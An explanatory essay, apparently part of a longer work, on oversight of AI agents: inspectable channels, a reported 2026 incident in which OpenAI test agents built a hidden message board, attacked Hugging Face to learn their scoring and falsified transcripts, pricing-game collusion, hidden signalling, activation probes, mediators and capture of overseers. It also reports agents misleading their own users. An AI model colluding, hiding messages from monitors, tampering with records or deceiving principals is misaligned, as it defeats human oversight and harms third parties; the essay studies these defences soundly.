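The freight agents' favours don't appear in any contract, but they may appear in the agents' messages. The carrier's agent might write that it will overlook a heavy load, and the retailer's agent might reply that it can forget about a late truck. A manager who read that exchange would learn of the side agreement before it had done her much harm.

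A person who relies on reading agents' messages needs an inspectable channel, which has three separate properties. All of the agents' messages pass through it, somebody keeps a record that the agents cannot change, and a person or a trusted tool can understand the record. Suppose the companies running the agents log every message on their own system, but the agents also leave each other important notes on a public website. The log is accurate and readable, but it leaves out those notes. A system that carries every message but deletes it after a day is also inadequate because it keeps no lasting record, and a complete archive of phrases that only the agents understand is inadequate because nobody else can interpret it.

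### Agents that built their own message board

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents that were mostly supposed to work alone, each on an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent left a note on a shared internal service asking others for a missing file. Other agents found and answered such notes, and the service became a message board. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using it. But the leaders who handled an outage of the service in July did not know about the board, and their staff wiped it only because they were rebuilding the service. By 8 July agents had set up a new one.

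The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI to study the days that followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how their test would be scored. OpenAI's security team received the alert that led to their discovery on 19 July, eleven days after the new board appeared.

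Many of these agents were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The incident is strong evidence that capable agents may open a channel nobody gave them. It shows much less about whether people can detect such a channel, because OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, did not run on these tests. According to Anderson, OpenAI had switched monitoring off intentionally. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, since OpenAI used its investigation to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour.

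This was not the only such board. In *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark describes 18,000 posts made on an obscure German wiki in mid-June by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. Anderson describes copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Any place where one agent can make a change that another can see is a possible channel, so a designer who wants every message to pass through one system must close off a great many places.

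### Keeping and reading the record

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, and the agents had put false entries in roughly 7% of them. All the false entries METR found were small tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. Judging by their reasoning, the agents wanted to fool the test's automated scorer and were not thinking about human readers.

Some agents also found editable logs on their own machines, but they correctly concluded that the real record was somewhere else. The freight companies should likewise keep their log where neither agent can reach it. The service that delivers the messages should write the log, so that it records the text that arrived. Each company can then store its own copy and compare hashes with the other every day to catch any later change.

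A complete and accurate log may still be too long for people to read. At ten seconds each, 70,000 messages would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. METR's investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable" and which missed some of the tampering. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days.

People may also read a message without understanding it. The American Federal Communications Commission auctions radio spectrum under rules that forbid bidders to collude. In an earlier auction, the auctioneer had every bid on file, but Alwen, shelat and Visconti recount in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* that the bidders got around these rules by signalling during the bidding, and so divided the licences cheaply.

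Somebody must also act on what the record contains. OpenAI's team saw the first board in May, but the information did not reach the people who needed it in July. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The freight companies could adopt a similar rule for new contracts, since a short delay would usually do little harm.

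### Collusion without messages

Agents can also collude without exchanging messages that people could inspect. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers favour the cheapest. Every seller paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately. One pointed out in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic then removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

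Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also end up at the same price if they competed hard. Judging collusion requires knowing how far the price is above cost, which Anthropic does not report. High prices are plausible here, though, since Keppo and colleagues' agents charged more than the competitive level without instructions to collude.

A public price list can sustain high prices because it exposes any seller that cuts them. Suppose *n* sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit of 1 in each round. A seller that undercuts the rest takes nearly all of that profit once, after which the others match its price and nobody earns anything. Let *p* be the chance of another round. A seller that keeps to the high price can expect

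1 / (*n*(1 − *p*)),

which is more than 1 when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. The threshold is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight. The sellers don't have to discuss any of this if each can see what the others charge.

Openness can help the agents more than their principals. In a study by Keppo and colleagues, agents charged less when one of them saw less of its competitor's past prices. A company that keeps a detailed record of its agents' dealings should show it to people and, as far as the work allows, keep it from the agents.

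The freight agents could also reach their arrangement without exchanging messages, so the managers need to see the agents' actions alongside their messages. A monthly count of overweight loads, queries, late trucks and claims would reveal a pattern that doesn't appear in the chat log.

### Hidden content and collusion-free protocols

In 1984, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the basic problem with monitoring messages. In his example, two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange. Simmons showed that a letter can look innocent to the warden and still carry hidden content.

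The prisoners can do this because they have some freedom in what they write. If a sender can choose among *k* messages that all look equally normal, the choice can carry up to log₂ *k* bits to someone who knows the code. Eight harmless versions of a reply are enough for three bits, and a hidden yes or no takes only one. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

Cryptographers have tried to remove the freedom to hide information in the choice between valid messages. Lepinski, Micali and shelat, in *Collusion-Free Protocols* (2005), allowed each participant only one valid message at every step, so that any other message raises an alarm. Their method relied on physical envelopes. Alwen, shelat and Visconti instead sent all messages through a go-between that adds fresh randomness to each one, so that hidden information doesn't get through. They call the go-between a mediator,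 but "relay" is a clearer name because it represents nobody and proposes no terms.

Alwen, Katz and colleagues, in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, extended this method to any number of participants and any calculation with fixed rules. Suppose that each freight agent submits a secret limit price, and that the calculation returns the midpoint if a deal is possible. Leaving out several safeguards against a dishonest relay, the protocol works like this:

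1. An agent and the relay jointly compute the agent's next message, and the relay receives the result.
2. If the agent drops out or sends something invalid, the relay puts a dummy in its place, so the other agent does not notice the interruption.
3. The relay sends the other agent a commitment to the message, which is like a locked box. The relay uses fresh randomness, so the outside of the box reveals nothing about the content or about any choice the sender made.
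4. At the end, the relay and each agent jointly compute the result that this agent is entitled to see, such as a price of $1,050.

The agents see only locked boxes and the final result. An agent can still make the whole calculation fail, which gives the others one bit of information. The 2008 version allowed more signalling, because an agent could choose the round in which to quit. In a protocol with 1,024 rounds, that choice could carry about ten bits.

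The agreed price can also carry a signal, because the calculation is supposed to reveal it. If the agents can set the price to the cent, there are 30,001 possible prices from $900 to $1,200, enough to encode almost 15 bits. Rounding to the nearest $50 leaves seven prices, which can encode less than 3 bits. A manager is also more likely to ask about an unexplained difference of $50 than one of a cent.

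The guarantee holds only if the relay is honest, the participants have no other contact, and the rules of the calculation are fixed beforehand. An Israeli health fund came close to these conditions in an auction for insurance companies by putting the bidders in separate rooms, searching them for phones and sending an auctioneer from room to room. An agent that needs the internet for its work can't be isolated this way. Even isolated participants, as Lepinski and colleagues acknowledge, might signal through the timing of their messages, and no protocol can undo what they agreed before they arrived.

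Negotiation in ordinary language does not meet the last assumption. When two agents discuss why a truck was late, no fixed rule determines which replies are valid or what a scrambled reply would have to preserve. A relay could paraphrase each message, which would remove many signals hidden in word choice. But agents can also signal through what they choose to mention, and the relay cannot remove those signals without changing the message's content. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* cites earlier experiments in which paraphrasing was not enough.

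The freight companies can still use part of the idea. Their agents could exchange prices, pickup times, weights and penalties through a form with rounded numbers, and leave anything that needs an explanation to people. This would make it much harder for the agents to signal to each other through routine contracts. It would be inconvenient for unusual loads, and it would not stop the agents from doing each other favours that need no signal.

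### Detecting collusion inside the models

If the agents' messages reveal little, the models' internal activity may be more useful. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere tested whether these numbers differ when agents collude.

They first trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of agents in 50 committee scenarios. Four agents voted on a decision, and in half of the runs two of them had secret instructions to steer the vote. The probe gives each agent a score, and several methods combine the scores into a verdict on the group. One method subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.7, which suggests that two agents are behaving differently from the other two, while 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 give only 0.1.

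The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining, on new kinds of collusion, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. They also tested them on a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and uses a code hidden in table talk to tell a partner when to bet high. The table shows the AUROC of the best of five methods for each model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

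| Model | Committee votes | New scenarios | Blackjack with hidden signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The blackjack results are impressive because reading the conversation hardly helped to detect collusion. In Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, a researcher reports that when Claude Sonnet 5 was told to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every game as collusion, including the honest ones.

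The table slightly overstates how well the probes would work in practice, since the best method varied and a company would have to choose one in advance. On GPT-OSS 20B, the method that compares the two highest scores with the two lowest reached only 0.40 at blackjack, which is worse than guessing. Larger groups also made detection harder. With eight Qwen agents instead of four in the new scenarios, the best score fell to between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many agents colluded.

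A company also has to limit false alarms. When set to wrongly flag 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of the collusion in the new scenarios. The researchers consider this too weak to be the only check, but it could help the freight manager decide what to read. If the probe worked as well on her 200 hourly requests, it would flag about 2 of the 5 harmful ones and about 2 harmless ones. Reading those four carefully would be better than skimming all 200.

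But the agents in all these scenarios had instructions to collude. The researchers also ran a task much like Cahyono's code-checking experiment, and at least one agent approved unverified work in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. Reading what the agents wrote also helped little, because they stated a collusive reason in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Many of these agents may have been using poor judgement, in which case there was no collusive intention for a probe to find.

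The method also requires access to the activations of every agent in the group. A company has this access if it runs all the agents itself on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The retailer does not have access to the activations of the carrier's agent, and may not have access to those of its own agent if that agent runs on a commercial model. The companies that supply the models could run the probes for their customers. For the freight contracts, both suppliers would have to negotiate an agreement to run the probes and share their scores.

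### Restricting agents or giving them a good channel

The simplest way to stop agents from conspiring is to stop them from communicating. Part of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident was to improve isolation and tighten limits on internet access. METR concluded that the agents reached some milestones together that they probably could not have reached alone, so keeping them apart would have limited the damage.

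Isolating agents also causes problems, even for principals who worry about collusion. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common practices. OpenAI also says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. Google DeepMind researchers whose experiment Clark describes favour transparent, auditable channels for groups of agents.

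A good official channel should also make unofficial ones more suspicious. Suppose 100 isolated agents look for an unauthorised channel because they need a file or help, and 10 others do so because they want to collude. About 9% of alerts about unauthorised channels would then involve a would-be colluder. If an official channel satisfies 90 of the 100 agents with innocent reasons, the figure rises to 50%. OpenAI's first board began with a request for a missing file, so agents do sometimes have innocent reasons. But nobody has yet shown that a monitored channel would draw most agents away from the alternatives.

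Such a channel would not have suited OpenAI's tests, which were meant to measure what each agent could do alone. Those agents lacked a way to tell a person that a task seemed impossible and then stop. OpenAI is now training its models to do this. The freight agents need something similar, such as a button that sends a dispute to both managers without counting against either agent's score.

Developers also have to avoid teaching agents to hide collusion from monitors. Anderson warns that if training rewards collusion and a monitor penalises only the visible kind, models may learn subtler forms. Developers should therefore remove the reward for collusion where they can, and be cautious about using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal.

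On balance, the freight companies should give their agents one convenient channel and block the others as well as they can. They should treat any message outside that channel as a reason to pause new contracts. Blocking alone is a poor plan for capable agents. Researchers say in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

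### Agents that want to avoid the channel

Inspectable channels work fairly well against unintended evasion when agents put their reasons into words. An agent that isn't trying to hide a bad habit may describe it openly, as the agents on OpenAI's board described their cheating. But habits often form without discussion, and then the evidence is in the number of queries and claims rather than in the messages.

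Agents that evade the channel out of self-interest have a reason to keep incriminating words out of it. They may use another route, hide their meaning, or coordinate by watching each other's actions. The argument for reading their messages then fails, because it depends on the important ones being there to read. A form with rounded numbers works better, since it limits what agents can say through the official channel whether or not they want to collude. It still depends on the companies closing the other routes, and the events at OpenAI suggest that this gets harder as agents become more capable.

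The safeguard is weaker still when copies of a model evade it together, because they may hardly need to communicate. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Choosing a name is much easier than organising a fraud, but if copies can predict each other this well, cutting the connection between them does not ensure that they act independently. The log also needs a reader from a different model family, as Anderson recommends.

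An advantage of probes is that they don't depend on agents distrusting each other or writing anything down, though they do depend on agents being unable to disguise their activations. The Oxford paper cites follow-up work by Das and colleagues, who told colluding agents that someone was monitoring them. The probes still scored most colluding runs higher than honest ones, but a fixed alarm threshold sometimes caught far fewer of them. Nobody knows how well probes would work against agents that had learned to defeat them.

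Records of physical events, such as those from the depot scale and the warehouse gate, are the most reliable check on agents acting together, provided a person compares them with the agents' queries and claims. These records cover only what somebody thought to measure, and they reveal a loss only after it has begun.

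## Mediators that represent people in negotiations between agents

Logs, caps and approval gates check what two agents have already said or agreed. A mediator can bring in people's interests earlier, while the agents are still negotiating terms. In the freight example, each contract under the side agreement leaves people 10 worse off, but the agents never discuss this loss because neither agent's score includes it. A mediator assigned to protect those people would have to count it.

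Game theorists developed mediators for a different purpose, to help the players themselves. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable entity that asks players for the right to play on their behalf, and then acts as it specified beforehand. The mediator can't force players to use it. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) also describes a weaker kind, which only recommends moves that players are free to ignore.

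### How delegating becomes the best move

*Group Dominant Strategies* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). They get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

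The mediator offers both players a contract. If both delegate to it, it plays C for both. If only one delegates, it plays D for that player. Delegating becomes a third move, M. The game is symmetric, so the table shows only one player's payoffs.

| Player's own move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects | Other player delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (C)** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect (D)** | 6 | 1 | 1 |
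| **Delegate (M)** | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Against a player who cooperates or defects, delegating earns the same as defecting. Against a player who delegates, it earns 4, while defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Delegating is therefore never worse than the other moves, and is better when the other player also delegates. Both players delegating is an equilibrium, and no joint switch would leave both better off. Both defecting is also an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because either player could switch to delegating without losing anything.

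The mediator achieves this without fines or payments, and it only has to know who has delegated. To give such a strong guarantee in most other games, it would also need to see the moves of the players who haven't delegated. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a more general result by Monderer and Tennenholtz, that every symmetric game has a contract that makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and maximizes social welfare.

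### A person outside the game

"Social welfare" in that result means the welfare of the players. Suppose the players are the two freight agents and the payoffs are their scores. Cooperating means ignoring the other side's lapses, and defecting means accepting that favour without returning it. The carrier's driver is affected by the outcome but has no move in the game. If both agents challenge each other as they should, the driver loses nothing. If both ignore lapses, he drives overloaded trucks, and the extra danger lowers his welfare by 10, measured in the same unit as the agents' scores.

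When the mediator is available, both agents delegate to it. Their combined score rises from 2 to 8, and the driver loses 10. The mediator follows its contract exactly, but the driver would have been better off without it. Two agents that expected never to meet again would otherwise have defected, but the mediator lets them collude in a single meeting.

A mediator can protect its players and still do this. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes one that tries to improve outcomes for those who delegate without making any of them worse off. The driver hasn't delegated anything, so that protection doesn't reach him. A mediator that represents people needs a wider constraint:

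*No joint action may leave a principal or a named third party worse off than no deal would, unless that person consents.*

If *uᵢ*(*a*) is the value of joint action *a* to person *i*, and *n* stands for no deal, the mediator may choose *a* only if *uᵢ*(*a*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*n*) for everyone on the list who hasn't consented. The agents' scores don't affect which actions are allowed. In the example, the mediator can no longer play C for both agents, so it plays D for both and the driver is safe.

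Requiring consent still allows bargains that do more good than harm. Suppose night deliveries would earn the two companies an extra 6, and the driver values the sleep he would lose at 4. The constraint blocks the plan if he gets nothing in return, but if the companies offer him 5, he can accept and everyone gains.

"No deal" needs a fixed meaning, or the agents can manipulate it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* compares agreements with what two countries' representatives would do if told to play as well as they could. That default could include war, and almost any contract looks good compared with war. The freight companies should compare new terms with the last contract that people approved, or with having no dealings at all, so that an agent can't get bad terms accepted by threatening something worse.

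The list of third parties who can veto a contract also needs limits. If it included everybody, a rival carrier could veto any contract it had hoped to win. A reasonable list would include people whose safety, property or existing rights the contract affects, but not those who only lose a sale.

A harder problem is that the constraint removes the bargain that made the agents want to delegate, and a game-theoretic mediator can't stop them from dealing directly. As with approval, the companies would have to declare that only contracts that have gone through the mediator bind them, but the agents could still exchange favours that need no contract.

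### Delegate, broker and guardian

A mediator might represent people in three different roles, which call for different powers and different knowledge.

| Role | Acts for | Power | Needs to know | Can learn it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | One person | Negotiates and accepts terms within limits | What that person values and would give up | An interview, past choices, questions along the way |
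| Broker | All sides equally | Proposes terms | How each side ranks the possible terms | Private statements, and criticism of drafts |
| Guardian | Principals and named third parties | Refuses terms, but cannot propose any | What each person would have without the deal, and what the deal changes | A list of protected interests that those people have checked, and physical records |

Combining the roles creates conflicts of interest. In the earlier pricing example, a broker that knew the carrier's $900 minimum and the retailer's $1,200 maximum could propose $1,050. If the broker were also the retailer's delegate, it could propose $901 instead. A guardian that could propose terms might block a good contract until the agents accepted a clause that favored the guardian's operator.

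The guardian needs to know the least about people's wishes. It can check whether the load exceeds the legal weight without knowing whether the driver likes early starts, and fixed code can do this check using the depot scale. A delegate has to understand a person well enough to make trade-offs for them, and researchers have tested how well AI agents do this.

### What an agent learns from an interview

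In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. One employee's agent judged his taste well but did not know what he owned, and he received a snowboard identical to one he already had.

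A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well agents knew their principals' preferences. Employees brought books to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about their reading. Each also ranked ten books. The agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs in the same order as their principals, or about 27 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a chat, which is fair, but it is a weak basis for signing contracts. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, and bad trading mattered much less.

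Agents can also know exactly what a person wants and still shop for it poorly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents searched for restaurants, questioned the restaurants' agents and placed orders. When the search returned the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. But with ordinary search, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A freight agent with the same bias would tend to hire the first carrier to reply. The models tested are old now, so the size of these effects may have changed.

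### Whether people notice a weak delegate

Microsoft's market used synthetic customers, but Project Deal had real ones, who could complain about their agents. It also included a second experiment that the participants didn't know about. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

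Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals.

Participants then saw their results from all four runs, without knowing which models had produced them. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results.

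With 28 people, that split could easily be due to chance, and a modest real preference could also go undetected. A few dollars on a second-hand lamp may not be worth noticing either. Still, the participants could compare the outcomes side by side. A freight manager sees only the contract her agent obtained, and she can't tell from it what a better agent would have paid.

Asking principals whether they are satisfied is therefore a poor test of a delegate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) instead compares the results agents get when bargaining over supply contracts with those game theory predicts for skilled negotiators. This can show whether an agent created value, gave it to the other side, or destroyed it by delaying or accepting terms worse than no deal. A company without such a benchmark could have a second model simulate a sample of its negotiations and compare the prices.

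Telling a weak delegate to bargain harder probably won't make it negotiate as well as a stronger one. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for people's asking prices. In Project Swap, too, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

### Keeping the person in the negotiation

The agents in Project Deal never checked back with anyone. Pan, Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when agents do in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), using 11,200 simulated negotiations across seven games and eight models. In one condition, the agent had a written description of its user's interests. In another, it had to learn those interests from a user, played by a language model, who gave guidance at the start, answered questions and had to consent to the final deal.

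The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain fell to 7.0% when the user took part only in the opening conversation and then replied with stock phrases, and it disappeared when the user gave only stock phrases throughout. An opening consultation therefore provided about half the benefit, which is encouraging for a manager with 200 contracts to handle.

Much of that benefit may have come at the other side's expense. The largest gains were in haggling over one price and in splitting $100. In the two games where both players could gain by swapping items they valued differently, Pan and colleagues found no significant improvement.

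The agents also behaved worse with a user present. In 14.3% of games they misled or pressured their own user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48, or by inventing a deadline. They were also untruthful or misleading towards the other side roughly twice as often. This didn't raise payouts, so it looks more like a failing than a tactic. The users were simulated and another model judged the transcripts, so the exact rates may not carry over to real users. Still, the result is a good reason to have fixed code report both the current offer and the summary of a finished contract to the user.

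In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with a different form of AI help in each of three games. An advisor suggested offers, a coach commented on the person's own offers, and a delegate traded on the person's behalf. 44% of people liked the advisor best and 19% the delegate, but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. With the other two, people altered or ignored the AI's better offers. Delegates also raised the gains of players trading without assistance by 21.6%.

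The two experiments measured different things, so this result may not contradict the finding that a user's involvement helps. Pan and colleagues counted one side's earnings, while Zhu and colleagues counted everyone's. A person who steps in to push for a larger share can benefit herself but spoil a trade that would have benefited all three players. The chip game also had nobody like the driver, who is outside the trade but could be hurt by a generous deal. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting the AI act unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. For freight, the companies should reverse that default whenever the guardian finds a possible loss, and treat no response as a refusal.

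### Brokers between people

The best-known test of an AI broker predates these trials. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the "Habermas machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in four steps:

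1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a simulated election picked the drafts to show.
3. The group ranked those drafts and privately criticised the winner.
4. The machine revised the statement, and the group voted again.

In 75 of the groups, one member who had some training and was promised a bonus acted as a human mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. In other groups, the gap between the shares of people for and against a position widened by about eight percentage points, so the groups moved towards agreement. Groups that only read each other's opinions showed no such movement. Minorities averaged 29% of a divided group, and their views received a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in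 the revised ones.

The human mediators weren't professionals, and the groups they persuaded converged in a similar way, so the private consultation may matter more than the AI. Tessler and colleagues name contract negotiation as a possible use, but their participants had no money at stake and little reason to misstate their views. A carrier asked for its lowest price has a strong reason to overstate it.

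A broker must also understand everyone equally well. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a follow-up to the study, warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Some people's votes could then be wrong even if the election counts every vote equally.

### When people disagree

Representing people is harder when they want different things. The Habermas machine combines rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticises this rule because even a slight majority can override a minority. Minorities did receive extra weight on average across experiments, but the paper argues for a rule that guarantees them influence every time. Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), objects to the goal of consensus, arguing that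 Habermas never said deliberation should aim at it.

A freight broker has an easier task, because the two companies only need terms that each prefers to no deal, not a shared opinion. The no-worse-off constraint protects every person on the list, whether or not they are in the majority, but it can also block most contracts. If 20 people each had an independent 10% chance of refusing a given contract, only about 12% of contracts would get through. The guardian should therefore act on losses that somebody can check, and leave mere dislike to the negotiation.

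It can be tempting for a mediator to reach agreement through vague wording. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a group statement on a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. The statements that best represented the agents' opinions tended to be too general to act on, and the most specific ones won less support. For example, two freight companies might both accept a clause requiring "reasonable loads" and then disagree about whether a particular truck is too heavy.

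### When wishes change

An agent may still be acting on wishes it learned from a person months earlier. Habermolt lets users correct anything their agent has written, and emails them each week about the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform, only 8 revised one. Some of the others may have been content, but so few revisions give little reason to rely on people to catch mistakes afterwards. Corrections also affected only what the agent did next, leaving its old opinions on similar topics unchanged.

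Low and colleagues suggest asking users whether the agent got something wrong or they have changed their minds. In a contract negotiation, if the retailer's agent misread its instructions, the manager should be able to stop every unsigned draft based on the error. If she has changed her mind, the carrier can still expect her to honour what she signed. Her instructions could also expire after, say, 90 days, which would force a new consultation without relying on her to remember.

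### People with no delegate

The driver didn't hire an agent, and he may not know that the negotiation is happening. An AI system could speak for him, but Habermolt's results are a reason for caution. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, though nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their users. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but the agents' opinions may have come from the model rather than from their users. An AI system speaking for a driver whom nobody has interviewed would have even less information about him.

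It would be better to ask a real person with a duty to the absent people, such as a union representative or a safety officer, to write the guardian's list and give or refuse consent for them. That person can't foresee everyone a contract might hurt. To protect people nobody can name, such as other motorists on the carrier's route, the guardian can enforce fixed limits on weight and driving hours that the two companies cannot waive.

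## How a mediator can be captured or manipulated

The retailer and the carrier now rely on a guardian to refuse harmful terms, but the guardian protects nobody if it has come to serve the two freight agents. A mediator or overseer is captured when it serves those it should check.

A guardian can also pass a bad contract while staying loyal. Suppose it lets through a truck that is two tonnes overweight. If the carrier's agent gave it a false weight, the agent manipulated it. If the guardian confused pounds with kilograms, it made an error. If it knew the true weight and passed the truck because smooth contracts raise its own score, the agents have captured it. The difference matters because better data fixes manipulation but not capture. One test is to give the guardian the correct weight and ask again. A loyal guardian will change its decision, while a captured one will probably find another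 reason to pass the truck, unless it realises it is being tested.

### Routes to capture

The most familiar way to capture the guardian is a side payment, a reward from the agents for its silence. If the freight agents rate the guardian after every contract, and its developer keeps the versions with the best ratings, a good rating works as a bribe. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989) lists human equivalents such as entertainment, campaign contributions and the prospect of a job.

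A guardian can favor the agents without being bribed if it shares their interests or origin. If its developer scores it on the number of contracts closed, it has the same incentive as the agents to close deals. It may also reason as the agents do if it runs on the same model.

The agents may also control the guardian's information. They can manipulate the guardian by giving it false reports, but its dependence on them for information can also lead to capture. A guardian that needs the carrier's agent to explain every delay has a reason to avoid refusals that might lead the agent to stop explaining.

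Finally, the guardian may slowly adopt the agents' outlook. Idowu and colleagues take the term "cognitive capture" from research on regulators who deal with an industry for so long that they come to share its views without noticing. A guardian that remembers several hundred friendly exchanges might start to treat waiving penalties as normal.

### The price of silence

The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of a bribed supervisor in 1986. An earlier version, his *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), has a hierarchy of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In one example, a worker makes parts, an engineer inspects a sample, and the owner sees only that a delivery has arrived. An engineer on a fixed wage gains nothing by lying, so the owner only has to pay that wage to learn what the engineer knows.

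Suppose the owner cuts the worker's pay for each faulty part, and the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Like the gold miner and the employee who weighs the gold, the worker and the engineer then do better by deceiving the owner. In this extreme case the engineer's reports are worthless and the owner shouldn't hire him. Tirole cites the sociologist Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their workers.

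The owner can respond by paying for disclosure. Let *S* be what the agent gains from the supervisor's silence and *r* the reward for speaking. Secret payments are wasteful, because the parties have to disguise them. In Laffont and Tirole's version, giving the supervisor a benefit worth 1 costs the payer 1 + *λ*, where *λ* measures how hard it is to pay secretly. The agent will spend at most *S*, so the supervisor stays honest if

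*r* ≥ *S* / (1 + *λ*).

The freight agents' side agreement is worth 20 to each of them, so *S* is 40. If hiding a payment wastes half of it, *λ* is 1 and the guardian can receive at most 20. A disclosure reward of 20 is then enough, and it is much less than the 100 that people would otherwise lose. If the agents can bribe the guardian through ratings, nothing is wasted, so *λ* is zero and the reward has to be 40, which would cost more than abolishing the ratings.

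The companies can also reduce the stake. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) concludes that organisations respond to the threat of capture by reducing what interest groups stand to gain from regulation. If the companies changed their agents' scores so that each agent gained 0.5 instead of 2 from a collusive contract, *S* would fall to 10 and a reward of 5 would be enough.

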